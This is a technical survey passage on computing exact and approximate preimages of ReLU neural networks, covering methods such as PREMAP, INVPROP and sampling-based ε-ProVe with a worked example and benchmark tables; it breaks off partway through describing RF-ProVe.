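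Two checks reveal most of these faults. First, the volumes of all the decision regions should add up to the volume of the input domain, as they do in the example (3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4). A larger total points to duplicates, and a smaller one to missing pieces. Volumes are hard to compute when the network has many input variables, but the second check still works: we run the network on random inputs and compare its decisions with the preimage. An accepted input that lies in no piece shows that one is missing, and a rejected input well inside a piece shows that the piece is wrong. Mismatches very close to a boundary are usually rounding errors. Random inputs rarely hit a very thin piece, so passing this check doesn't prove that the preimage is complete.

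### Other ways to compute it exactly

Forets and Schilling, and Maire before them, use essentially the same backward procedure. Maire's version first finds which outputs each linear piece of the activation function can produce, intersects them with Y, and then maps the result back to inputs. For ReLU this adds unnecessary work. When all n neurons are off, the only possible output is the zero point. Describing that point takes at least n + 1 inequalities, although the final answer, "all n incoming numbers are nonpositive", takes only n. Forets and Schilling instead check whether the zero point lies in Y, and keep the whole region if it does or discard it if it doesn't. They also removed assumptions in earlier algorithms that ruled out ReLU, such as the requirement that the activation function can produce every value.

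In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) keep the outputs as symbols and derive one formula for each combination of signs. Each formula expresses the inputs in terms of the outputs and some bounded free variables. One can then substitute a particular output to get its preimage without repeating the computation.

This generality takes a lot of computation. To find the limits, Nancy and colleagues use Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time from a system of inequalities. It sorts the inequalities into lower and upper limits on the variable, then requires every lower limit to be at most every upper limit. Ten lower and ten upper limits produce 100 new inequalities, many of them redundant, and eliminating the next variable multiplies them again. Nancy and colleagues calculate that the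 total time is double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. They suggest computing only some of the solutions, since most applications don't need all of them.

Their method also assumes that every square weight matrix has an inverse, which is almost certain for random weights. The example network breaks this assumption because the rows of its first weight matrix, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are negatives of each other. The substitution rule for linear layers still works because it doesn't need an inverse.

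Vincent and Schwager's method starts from the input side and explores the linear regions one at a time:

1. Run the network on any input and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down one inequality per neuron. Together they define the region of inputs with this pattern.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test one, a linear program finds how far the others alone would let its left-hand side rise. If it can't exceed the limit, the inequality is redundant.
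4. Each remaining inequality is a face of the region, with another region on the far side. Find the pattern there and add it to the list if it is new.
5. Repeat until no unexplored patterns remain.

Within each region the network is linear, so adding the inequalities that define Y gives that region's part of the preimage.

In the fourth step, flipping one neuron is not always enough. At (1.5, 0.8) in the example, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The region has a single face inside the box, the diagonal, and both neurons switch there. Flipping only the first would give the pattern "neither on", which holds only on the diagonal, so we have to flip both to reach the other half. In deeper networks, a neuron's incoming number may be 0 throughout one region but vary in the next, because a neuron in an earlier layer has switched on. Vincent and Schwager therefore update the pattern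 layer by layer when they cross a face.

This route has the advantage of visiting only patterns that occur. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, Vincent and Schwager cite an estimate of about N^d such patterns, usually far below the limit of 2^N. In a longer paper with the same main title, Vincent and Schwager (2022) show a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons that has 166 regions, compared with about a million conceivable patterns. The method can also stop early with a correct partial result, whereas a layer-by-layer computation gives no result until it finishes.

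The number of regions still becomes large. For networks with a few hundred neurons, Vincent and Schwager give a range of 100,000 to 1 million regions within a chosen set of inputs, and they know of no accurate way to predict the number without counting. With hundreds of inputs, as in image classification, the estimate N^d gives far too many regions to enumerate.

### Measured run times

Zhang and colleagues ran Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on two tasks. For the parking task, they trained a version of the network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, small enough for the exact method to finish. The other task used nine networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons, that advise pilots on changing altitude to avoid a collision.

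| Preimage | Conceivable patterns | Polytopes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot 1 | 1,048,576 | 10 | 3,111 |
| Parking lot 2 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 3,197 |
| Parking lot 3 | 1,048,576 | 7 | 3,184 |
| Parking lot 4 | 1,048,576 | 15 | 3,207 |
| Parking, average | 1,048,576 | 13 | 3,175 |
| Collision avoidance, average | 2,097,152 | 131 | 6,363 |

The parking runs took about 53 minutes each, whether the answer had 7 polytopes or 20. Adding one neuron doubled the time. Both tasks averaged 3.03 milliseconds per conceivable pattern, so the program apparently tested every pattern, including the empty ones. At that rate, 30 neurons would take more than five weeks and 40 would take about a century. Zhang and colleagues report that the method can't handle their controllers with two layers of 64 neurons.

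These figures reflect the program more than the difficulty of the problem, so an hour for 20 neurons is poor evidence that exact preimages are impractical to compute for small networks with few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 20 lines can divide a square into at most 211 regions. Vincent and Schwager's method would need up to 20 linear programs for each region, or about 4,000 in total, instead of a million tests. The collision-avoidance task has three inputs that vary, and 21 planes can divide a three-dimensional box into at most 1,562 regions.

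Matoba and Fleuret kept the computation manageable by shrinking the network. Julian and Kochenderfer had used five layers of 25 neurons to reproduce a table of the best advisories with 97% to 98% accuracy. Matoba and Fleuret trained their networks to predict the best advisory directly, rather than a score for each one, and reached a similar accuracy with two layers of 25. They then used the symmetry between left and right to exceed 97% with a single layer of 24 neurons. To plot the advisories, they used 16 neurons, with an accuracy of about 96%, and fixed the angle between the aircraft, which left two inputs. An exact preimage describes only the network it was computed from, so this approach works only if engineers are willing to deploy the smaller network.

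### Does a preimage cost as much as a verification?

Matoba and Fleuret write their conjecture as P = O(V), where P is the computation needed to find a preimage and V is the computation needed for one verification. This means P is at most some fixed multiple of V. They said they were working on a formal version, but their paper doesn't contain a proof.

A small network with one input shows what is wrong with the conjecture. Let t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5). On the interval [0,1], t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Chaining k copies of t takes 2k neurons. With one copy, the final output is at least 0.5 on [0.25,0.75]. With two, it is at least 0.5 on [0.125,0.375] and [0.625,0.875]. Each further copy doubles the number of intervals, so 20 copies, with 40 neurons, give 524,288 intervals. Because the intervals don't touch, an exact list of polytopes needs at least one polytope for each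 interval.

Verification is easy for the same network. We can find one input with an output of at least 0.5 by following a single piece back through the 20 copies. We can prove that no input gives an output of 1.1 because each copy maps [0,1] onto [0,1]. The conjecture therefore does not hold for every individual query if the preimage has to be a list of polytopes. It is more plausible for the hardest queries, where a verifier also examines an exponential number of patterns.

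Zhang and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the annual verification competition, on a controller that balances a pole on a cart and has two layers of 64 neurons. The verifier proved one property in 3.3 seconds and refuted another in 6.9. The exact preimage method can't process this network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the verifier's queries covered only small parts of the input space and the exact program wasted time on empty patterns.

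Vincent and Schwager's experiments on ACAS Xu allow a closer comparison, because their method examines the same regions whether it is computing a preimage or verifying a property. When a property held, the method had to examine every region, as it would to compute a preimage, and took about twice as long as the fastest existing exact method. When a property failed, it could stop at the first violation and was many times faster than that method. Most of the gap between P and V therefore comes from stopping early and from ruling out many patterns at once.

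Preimages can be worth computing even if the conjecture is false. Matoba and Fleuret wanted to replace a grid in which a verifier checks every cell for every advisory. For each advisory, a grid of |C| cells takes about |C| × V computation, compared with P for a preimage. With 64,000 cells, a preimage could take 64,000 times as much computation as a verifier call without exceeding the grid's total. The real margin is smaller because most neurons keep the same sign throughout a small cell, so a query about one cell takes much less computation than a query about the whole domain.

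## Bounding the preimage from inside and outside

Verifiers can handle much larger networks than the exact methods because they bound a network's output over a whole region instead of going through its activation patterns one by one. The same kind of bound can enclose a preimage. PREMAP, an algorithm from Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, uses such bounds to compute an under-approximation or an over-approximation made of polytopes, and tightens it until it is good enough or time runs out.

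### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Suppose a neuron's incoming number z lies between l and u for every input in the domain. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. A linear relaxation encloses its output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

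The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its error is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line gives −lu/(u − l). For a range from −2 to 2 this error is 1, and for a range from −1 to 1 it is 0.5, so narrower ranges give tighter bounds. The lower line passes through the origin, and we can choose its slope α.

To bound a score from below, we start at the output and work back. The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. We replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line, which can only lower the sum. The result is linear in that layer's incoming numbers, which are themselves weighted sums of the ReLU outputs one layer earlier. We substitute these sums and repeat the replacement until we reach the inputs. This gives a linear function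 of the inputs that lies below the score everywhere in the domain. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound. The pass visits each layer once, regardless of the number of activation patterns.

### Which bound gives which set

Let g(x) be a quantity that must be at least 0 for the network to make the decision, such as the margin y_1 − y_2. Suppose that linear functions L and U satisfy L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) throughout the domain.

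- If L(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0 as well. The inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 therefore form an under-approximation of the preimage.
- If g(x) ≥ 0, then U(x) ≥ 0 as well. The inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 therefore form an over-approximation.

Each condition cuts the domain with one flat boundary. When the output set is defined by several inequalities, PREMAP adds a linear layer that computes one such g for each, bounds them all in parallel, and intersects the results with the box.

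In the example network, the incoming numbers are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1, and both range from −2 to 2 on the whole box. The upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1, so

s ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = −1 − (z1 + z2)/2 = −1

because z1 + z2 is always 0. The lower bound is −1 everywhere, even at (1,1), where the true score is 1, so the under-approximation is empty. Adjusting α can't help, since both ReLUs have negative weights and the lower bound uses only their upper lines. We have to split the box. The table gives the result for parts of different sizes; the remaining parts follow by symmetry.

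| Part of the box | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Lower bound on s | Area of the under-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,2]×[0,2] | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| [0,1]×[0,2] | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | (x1 − x2 − 1)/3 | 0 |
| [0,1]×[0,1] | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1,2]×[0,1] | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 1 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |

After one split, at x1 = 1, the lower bound reaches 0 at only one point in each half, (1,0) on the left and (1,2) on the right, so the under-approximation still has no area. Splitting both halves at x2 = 1 gives four unit squares and makes the under-approximation exact. The network accepts every point in the two squares on the diagonal. In the other two, both neurons are stable, so the bound equals the score and the under-approximation ends exactly at the edge of the band. The total area is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

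Unlike interval arithmetic, linear bounds preserve the relationship between the two neurons. The terms in z1 and z2 cancel, so the square [0,1]×[0,1] can be classified without further splits. Linear bounds can also follow a slanted edge, unlike SIVIA's boxes.

The upper bound uses the lower lines, so here α matters. On the whole box,

s ≤ 1 − α1 z1 − α2 z2 = 1 − (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2)

With equal slopes, the bound is s ≤ 1, and the over-approximation is the entire box. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the bound becomes s ≤ 1 − x1 + x2, which cuts off the rejected triangle where the first input is too large and leaves an over-approximation of area 3.5. The opposite choice cuts off the other triangle. Both bounds are valid, so intersecting them would give the exact band, but PREMAP computes only one bound for each output inequality on each part.

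### How PREMAP refines the approximation

PREMAP first computes one polytope for the whole domain. It then repeatedly picks a part of the domain, splits it in two and computes a new polytope for each half.

To pick the next part, the method draws random inputs from each part and runs the network on them. For an under-approximation, it estimates how much of the preimage is still missing from a part by multiplying the part's volume by the share of samples that give the decision but lie outside the polytope. For an over-approximation, it instead counts the samples that lie inside the polytope but don't give the decision. It then picks the part with the largest estimate. Sampling errors can waste time, but they can't make the approximation wrong, because the linear bounds hold for every input whichever part comes first.

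**Splitting on an input** cuts the part in half along one coordinate. A common rule is to cut the longest side, but Zhang and colleagues found that this improves the volume slowly. PREMAP instead computes the polytopes that would result from splitting each coordinate and compares them. Comparing their volumes directly fails in cases like the example, where the first split leaves the under-approximation with no area whichever input we choose. PREMAP therefore uses a smooth score, to which each sampled input x contributes σ(L(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. This contribution is close to 1 when the bound L(x) is well above 0, close to 0 when it is well below, and 0.5 when it is 0.

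On the whole box of the example, L = −1 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the score over an area of 4 is about 1.1. After the first split the score rises to about 1.5, although the true area is still zero. After the split into four squares the score is 2.0, while the true area is 3. The score is a poor estimate of the volume, but it can rank splits before any of them has produced a usable polytope. On three controllers, choosing splits by score instead of by volume reduced the number of polytopes for under-approximations by 43.6% on average and the time by 51.0%.

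**Splitting on an unstable neuron** divides the part into the inputs that turn the neuron on and those that turn it off. The neuron is then linear on each side, so its relaxation error disappears. PREMAP uses the sampled inputs to pick the neuron whose split divides the part most evenly.

For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary between the two sides is flat. Deeper in the network it is bent and can't be a face of a polytope, so PREMAP replaces it using linear bounds on the neuron's incoming number. For an under-approximation, the safe choice is to require the lower bound to be at least 0 on the "on" side and the upper bound to be below 0 on the "off" side, which leaves out the strip in between. Zhang and colleagues correctly write that any linear function between the two bounds would also keep the polytopes disjoint, but an input in the strip may then fall in the polytope for the wrong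 side, where the relaxation no longer holds.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on small domains of three controllers, with a target coverage ratio of 0.75.

| Controller | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Seconds, input splits | Seconds, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (*cartpole*) | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Landing a spacecraft (*lunarlander*) | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
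| Rejoining a lead aircraft (*dubinsrejoin*) | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

One input split can stabilize many neurons at once, whereas a neuron split is guaranteed to stabilize only one. But trying a split on every input coordinate takes longer as the number of inputs grows, and for a digit image with 784 pixels, the polytopes from these trials can exceed a graphics processor's memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore use neuron splits for images.

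### Tuning the bounds

Ordinary verification chooses the slopes α to improve the worst-case bound, at the single input where it is lowest. PREMAP instead adjusts them to change the volume of the polytope. The volume itself is a poor guide for gradient methods, because a small change in α usually moves no sampled input across the boundary. PREMAP again uses a smooth estimate, here with N sampled inputs x_j from a part C and K output inequalities:

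volume ≈ (vol(C)/N) × Σ_j σ(−log(e^(−L_1(x_j)) + … + e^(−L_K(x_j))))

An input lies in the polytope only if the smallest of its K bounds is at least 0. The expression inside σ is a smooth substitute for that smallest bound. PREMAP adjusts α to increase the estimate for an under-approximation, and adjusts α in the upper bounds to decrease the estimate for an over-approximation. In the example, lowering the estimate for the upper bound pushes the slopes to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1, which cuts off one of the two rejected triangles.

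A neuron split should also tighten the ranges of other neurons. If we split the example on x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the second neuron's incoming number, x2 − x1, can't be positive on that side. But if we compute its range from the box alone, we still get −2 to 2. The first ReLU is now exact and the second keeps its old upper line, so the bound is

s ≥ 1 − z1 − (z2/2 + 1) = −(x1 − x2)/2

which is at least 0 only on the diagonal. The split has gained no area. We could find the correct range with linear programs, but updating a network of N neurons would take 2N of them after every split.

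Lagrange multipliers are a cheaper way to use the new condition. Since x1 − x2 ≥ 0 on this side, adding β(x1 − x2) to any expression can't make it smaller, as long as β ≥ 0. Therefore

x2 − x1 ≤ (x2 − x1) + β(x1 − x2) = (β − 1)(x1 − x2)

On the whole box, the right-hand side is at most 2 when β = 0, at most 1 when β = 0.5, and exactly 0 when β = 1. Setting β = 1 therefore proves that the second neuron is off. The score is then exactly 1 − x1 + x2, and the under-approximation on this side matches the true half of the band, with area 1.5. The other side works the same way, so splitting one neuron gives the whole preimage in two parts instead of four.

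PREMAP uses the multipliers in the bound on the output, not in the range of each neuron. In the example, the extra term they add would only loosen the bound, because the first neuron's incoming number is already an exact linear function of the inputs. When the split neuron is deeper, the extra term changes the weights on earlier ReLUs and can cancel some whose relaxation is loose. PREMAP tunes β together with α. For over-approximations, Zhang and colleagues found that the tuned multipliers were almost always close to 0 and made little difference.

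### Stopping at any time

PREMAP stops when its estimated coverage ratio reaches a target or when it reaches its limit on splits. Every intermediate result is a valid approximation, because each part always has its own polytope. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the random tuning of the bounds, a split never reduces the volume of an under-approximation.

PREMAP proves that every input in the polytopes gives the decision, but it only estimates the coverage ratio. The ratio's denominator is the volume of the exact preimage, which PREMAP estimates from random inputs, so a ratio of 0.9 means that the polytopes contain about 90% of the preimage.

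A loose approximation has a low coverage ratio but is still correct. A programming error, however, can make the under-approximation include inputs that don't lead to the decision, or make the over-approximation leave out inputs that do. Running the network on random inputs from inside the under-approximation or outside the over-approximation can reveal these errors.

### Using the output constraint to tighten every layer

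PREMAP computes the ranges of the hidden neurons from the input domain, which can be very wide. But the bounds only need to hold for inputs in the preimage, so INVPROP, an algorithm by Kotha and colleagues, uses the condition on the output to narrow the ranges of neurons in earlier layers.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x between −2 and 2, where we want the inputs with 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. The input domain alone limits the first neuron's input, x, to between −2 and 2. The output condition and the layers after that neuron limit it only to at most 1.02. Using all the constraints together, we can rule out negative x, because y would then be below 1. For the remaining values, y = 2x + 1, so x is at most 0.01. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.01, far narrower than the overlap of the two separate ranges, −2 to 1.02.

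INVPROP builds an over-approximation from half-spaces. For a chosen direction c, it computes a number m such that c·x ≥ m for every x in the preimage. Finding the largest such m requires an integer program with a variable for each unstable ReLU. INVPROP instead replaces the ReLUs with their linear relaxation and uses Lagrange multipliers γ ≥ 0 for the output inequalities. In the example network the condition is s ≥ 0, so subtracting γs from c·x can't increase it for any accepted input. The minimum of c·x − γs over the box is therefore a valid choice for m.

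Take c·x = x2 − x1. Without the output condition (γ = 0), the minimum over the box is −2, which excludes nothing. With γ = 1 and the upper bound s ≤ 1 − x1 + x2, we get

x2 − x1 − s ≥ x2 − x1 − (1 − x1 + x2) = −1

Every accepted input therefore satisfies x1 − x2 ≤ 1. The opposite direction gives x2 − x1 ≤ 1, and the intersection of the two half-spaces is the exact band. The calculation also shows that both neurons' incoming numbers lie between −1 and 1 for accepted inputs. This range halves the largest error of their upper lines.

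With INVPROP, better ranges in one layer of a deep network improve the ranges in the layers before and after it. INVPROP therefore sweeps through the layers repeatedly, from the last hidden layer to the input, and tunes α and γ for each bound by gradient ascent. On one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated sweeps narrowed the ranges in a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

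If INVPROP refines every layer, the computation grows with the square of the network's depth, because tightening each layer's ranges requires a pass through other layers. Kotha and colleagues suggest using the output condition only in layers near the output, and did this for an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons.

An intersection of half-spaces is also always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex set containing both of the example's rejected triangles is a hexagon of area 3, three times the triangles' combined area, and it includes (1,1), the centre of the accepted band. No choice of directions for the half-spaces can fix this, but splitting the box at x1 = 1 does, because each half then contains one triangle, which is convex.

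### How large a network the methods can handle

On small networks, PREMAP is much faster than exact computation. For the parking task, it took 1.1 seconds on average to reach a coverage ratio of 0.945 with four polytopes, while Matoba and Fleuret's exact method took 53 minutes. For the collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP took 10.8 seconds on average to reach 0.908 with 15 polytopes. The collision-avoidance averages are for one advisory. For another, the slowest of the nine over-approximations took 108 seconds and used 191 polytopes.

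INVPROP did slightly better on parking over-approximations, where a coverage ratio closer to 1 is better. It reached 1.059 in 0.8 seconds, compared with PREMAP's 1.081 in 1.1 seconds. PREMAP did better on larger controllers. For the *lunarlander* controller, it reached a coverage ratio of about 0.76 in 8 seconds with 12 polytopes, while INVPROP needed 325 seconds and 256 polytopes to reach about the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses parts and splits, and suggest combining these choices with INVPROP's tighter ranges. Kotha and colleagues, who developed INVPROP, made a similar suggestion.

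The time also depends on the domain. For *dubinsrejoin*, whose network has eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP needed 211 polytopes and 183 seconds on one domain. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the range of one input, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds.

Images are much harder. Zhang and colleagues tested a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons and allowed two kinds of change to an image. Noise could alter every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to a fixed amount. A patch could replace a small block of pixels with any values. They aimed for a coverage ratio of 0.75 for the region that the network classifies correctly.

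| Allowed change | Coverage without multipliers | Coverage with multipliers | Polytopes with multipliers | Seconds with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise up to 0.07 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 40 | 29 |
| Noise up to 0.08 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 290 | 218 |
| Noise up to 0.09 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 563 | 366 |
| 3×3 patch, centre | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4×4 patch, centre | 0.382 | 0.427 | 678 | 514 |
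| 7×7 patch, corner | 0.842 | 0.861 | 7 | 6 |
| 8×7 patch, corner | 0.033 | 0.214 | 954 | 677 |

The multipliers helped most with noise. At a noise level of 0.07, they reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40, and at 0.09 the method succeeded only with them. With or without multipliers, it missed the target for the 4×4 patch in the centre and the 8×7 patch in the corner. In both places, a patch seven pixels smaller gave a result within seconds, but the larger patch failed after several minutes.

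The number of inputs only partly explains these failures. Noise changes all 784 pixels, and raising its limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the domain by about 10^52. A 4×4 patch changes only 16 pixels, but each can take any value, so far more neurons become unstable. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a better warning sign than the number of inputs.

Over-approximation results need careful reading here because a method could meet the target without excluding any inputs. For a 10×10 patch in the centre, the whole domain already met the target of 1.25, because the network classified at least 80% of it correctly. Zhang and colleagues tightened the target to 1.1 for this patch, and PREMAP reached it with 387 polytopes.

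### The 2025 improvements to PREMAP

Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, changed three parts of PREMAP to handle larger image networks.

In the first change, the new version updates the ranges of other neurons after a split. It passes the split's condition back to earlier layers and the inputs, then updates the layers that follow. For example, if a neuron computes x1 + x2 − 3 on the box [0,2]×[0,2], turning it on requires both inputs to be at least 1. The resulting ranges are looser than those from a full optimization but much faster to compute. The updates don't always narrow the ranges. In the example network, the condition x1 ≥ x2 still lets each input range from 0 to 2.

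The second change is that the new version draws more samples when needed. Each split divides the sampled inputs between two parts, so after many splits some parts have hardly any left. To draw a new sample, the method starts from an input inside the part, picks a random direction, and moves to a random point along that line. If all samples fall on one side of a split, it can skip the other side. This is safe for an under-approximation, which at worst becomes smaller, but skipping a side that might contain accepted inputs would break the guarantee of an over-approximation.

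The third change is a new rule for choosing which neuron to split. The original rule favours even splits and doesn't account for how much a split would tighten the bounds. The new rule estimates how much relaxation error a split would remove and how strongly that error affects the output. Björklund and colleagues compared 12 scoring rules and found the original among the worst. In a test that added the changes separately, the new rule helped more than the tighter ranges, and the two together worked best.

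The comparison of the two versions used 500 combinations of a traffic-sign image and a randomly placed patch of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, with a target coverage ratio of 0.9 and a limit of ten minutes. On a convolutional network, the new version finished 358 cases and the old one 244. On a fully connected network, the counts were 408 and 351. This is better evidence than the digit results, which cover only a handful of settings, but the new version still failed on more than a quarter of the convolutional cases.

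Björklund and colleagues also report results for the 342 convolutional cases that needed at least one split, of which the new version finished 185 and the old one 54. These counts don't fit the totals, because even if the new version finished all 158 cases that needed no split, it would have 343 successes rather than 358. The new version clearly did better on the hard cases, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

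Both versions used neuron splits on the controllers. The new version reached the target coverage ratio of 0.75 in 37 seconds for *lunarlander* and 118 seconds for *cartpole*, while the old one had not reached it for either after ten minutes. For *dubinsrejoin*, the new version reached only 0.207 and the old one 0.000. PREMAP had reached 0.75 on the same controller with input splits in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the neuron splits probably caused the low coverage, as Björklund and colleagues also suggest.

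### Successors in 2026 and the problem of transformers

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes the inside and outside sets in a single run, whereas PREMAP needs one run for each. It applies to networks that use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. These polynomials are easy to bound because each one stays between its smallest and largest coefficients on its interval. BernBRS also passes the output condition back through the layers to shrink each part, much as INVPROP does, and chooses the split that should most reduce the gap between the upper and lower bounds. It can split several neurons at once without trying every combination. For example, splitting five neurons into three ranges each would give up to 243 parts, but BernBRS creates at most 11.

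Another way to find an inside set is to start from an outside one. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) finds a box that contains the preimage, then looks for the largest smaller set inside it whose computed outputs all stay in the target. If the smaller set also has to be a box, it can miss much of the preimage. In the example network, the outside box is the whole domain, and the largest box of accepted inputs has area 1, a third of the band's area.

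*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses approximate preimages during training to repeatedly map the regions where a network violates its safety conditions, instead of searching for one violation at a time.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so the relaxation has to enclose products as well as single-variable functions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) derives linear bounds for these layers and uses them for forward verification. Linear bounds on a transformer's output could in principle also enclose a preimage, but they might be too loose to be useful. Björklund and colleagues listed transformers as future work.

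In the closest result, Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to imitate a transformer block and classifier from TinyBERT, a small language model, and computed guaranteed inside and outside bounds on the imitation's preimage. They tested, but did not prove, how well these bounds match TinyBERT's behaviour, so the guarantee does not extend to TinyBERT.

### Choosing a bound and a split

An under-approximation is the right choice when wrongly including an input would be dangerous, for example when engineers want a region where a controller is certain to brake. An over-approximation is right when they need to find every input that could lead to an unwanted decision. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for controllers, states that must reach a target from states that may reach it. Computing both approximations shows which inputs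 are still uncertain, because the exact boundary of the preimage lies in the gap between the two.

An empty over-approximation proves that the decision never occurs. An empty under-approximation settles nothing, and neither does an over-approximation that fills the domain.

| Problem | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Up to about ten inputs | Input splits |
| Images or other inputs with hundreds of numbers | Neuron splits, with multipliers for an under-approximation |
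| Over-approximation of a region that is probably convex, in a shallow network | INVPROP with several directions |
| Over-approximation of a region in separate pieces | Splits that separate the pieces |
| Deep network | Output conditions only in the last few layers |

If the coverage ratio stops improving, shrinking the domain often helps more than running longer, because more neurons are then stable from the start. With few inputs, the other type of split is also worth trying. On *lunarlander*, splitting on inputs needed fewer polytopes but took longer than splitting on neurons.

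## Learning the preimage from samples, and networks built to be inverted

On large domains, PREMAP's proofs can take many minutes or fall short of the target coverage. Researchers can instead accept a statistical guarantee, which requires only running the network on random inputs, or train another kind of network whose preimages can be computed directly from its weights.

### What a clean sample shows

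Suppose we draw n inputs independently and uniformly from a box, and the network makes the decision for all of them. If a share p of the box lacked this property, such a clean sample would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This falls below δ once p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

share of the box that lacks the property < ln(1/δ)/n

For 3,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.1%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which is why sampling scales well.

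The bound still allows the box to contain a small region of rejected inputs. In the example network, the box [0,1.02]×[0,1] contains a rejected triangle at the corner (1.02,0). The triangle takes up 0.02% of the box, and 3,000 random samples miss it with probability 56%. With more inputs, a region can have little volume and still be wide. In a box with eight inputs, a region 42% as wide as the box in every direction takes up only 0.1% of the volume. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a region with the same share of the volume can be 99% as wide as the box.

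The calculation also assumes that we fixed the box before drawing the samples. Suppose an algorithm draws 10 samples in each of 1,000 boxes, and 30% of every box is bad. All 10 samples from a given box are good with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so about 28 boxes look clean by luck. If the algorithm keeps those 28 because their samples were good, the same samples are not evidence that the boxes are clean. Ten fresh samples from each box would reveal bad inputs in nearly all of them.

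### Earlier sampling methods

A group at the University of Verona developed several methods of this kind. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of a domain that violates a property, without locating the violations. Their CountingProVe algorithm samples violating inputs and cuts the domain at their median, so that about half lie on each side. It repeats this in a randomly chosen half until an exact count is feasible, then scales the count back up and multiplies it by 2^(−β) as a safety margin. On average, the result is 2^(−β) times the true share, so one run overestimates the share with probability below 2^(−β). The smallest result of t runs serves as a lower bound, which is too high with probability below 2^(−βt), or 0.8% with their settings. Running the algorithm on the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound in the same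 way.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to establish that between 0.45% and 5.01% of inputs violate a given property. Plain sampling works much better here. The group later tested a million random inputs on the same network and property in 0.6 seconds and estimated the share at 0.75%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe seems worthwhile only when violations are too rare to turn up in a random sample.

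*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe to locate the regions. It works like SIVIA but judges each box by fresh samples instead of interval arithmetic. It accepts a box if all the samples have the property and rejects it if none do.

Testing more boxes makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so each test has to be stricter. The number of samples needed per box grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes. For up to 10,000 boxes, Marzari and colleagues calculate that 3,250 samples per box give 99.9% confidence that every accepted box is at least 99.5% correct, and they used 3,500. On the same ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found boxes covering 97.5% of the domain in 27 seconds, close to the estimated 99.25% that satisfies the property. But it needed 2,462 boxes, too many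 for a person to read.

### How RF-ProVe works

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, from the same group, presents RF-ProVe, which is designed to produce fewer, larger boxes. It uses decision trees, which divide a domain by testing one input at a time, such as whether x1 is below 0.7, so each final part, or leaf, is a box.

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain, run the network on them, and label each by whether its output lies in the output set.
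2. Train many randomized trees on random resamples of these inputs. Each tree asks at most five questions in a row, so it has at most 32 leaves, and no leaf restricts more than five inputs.
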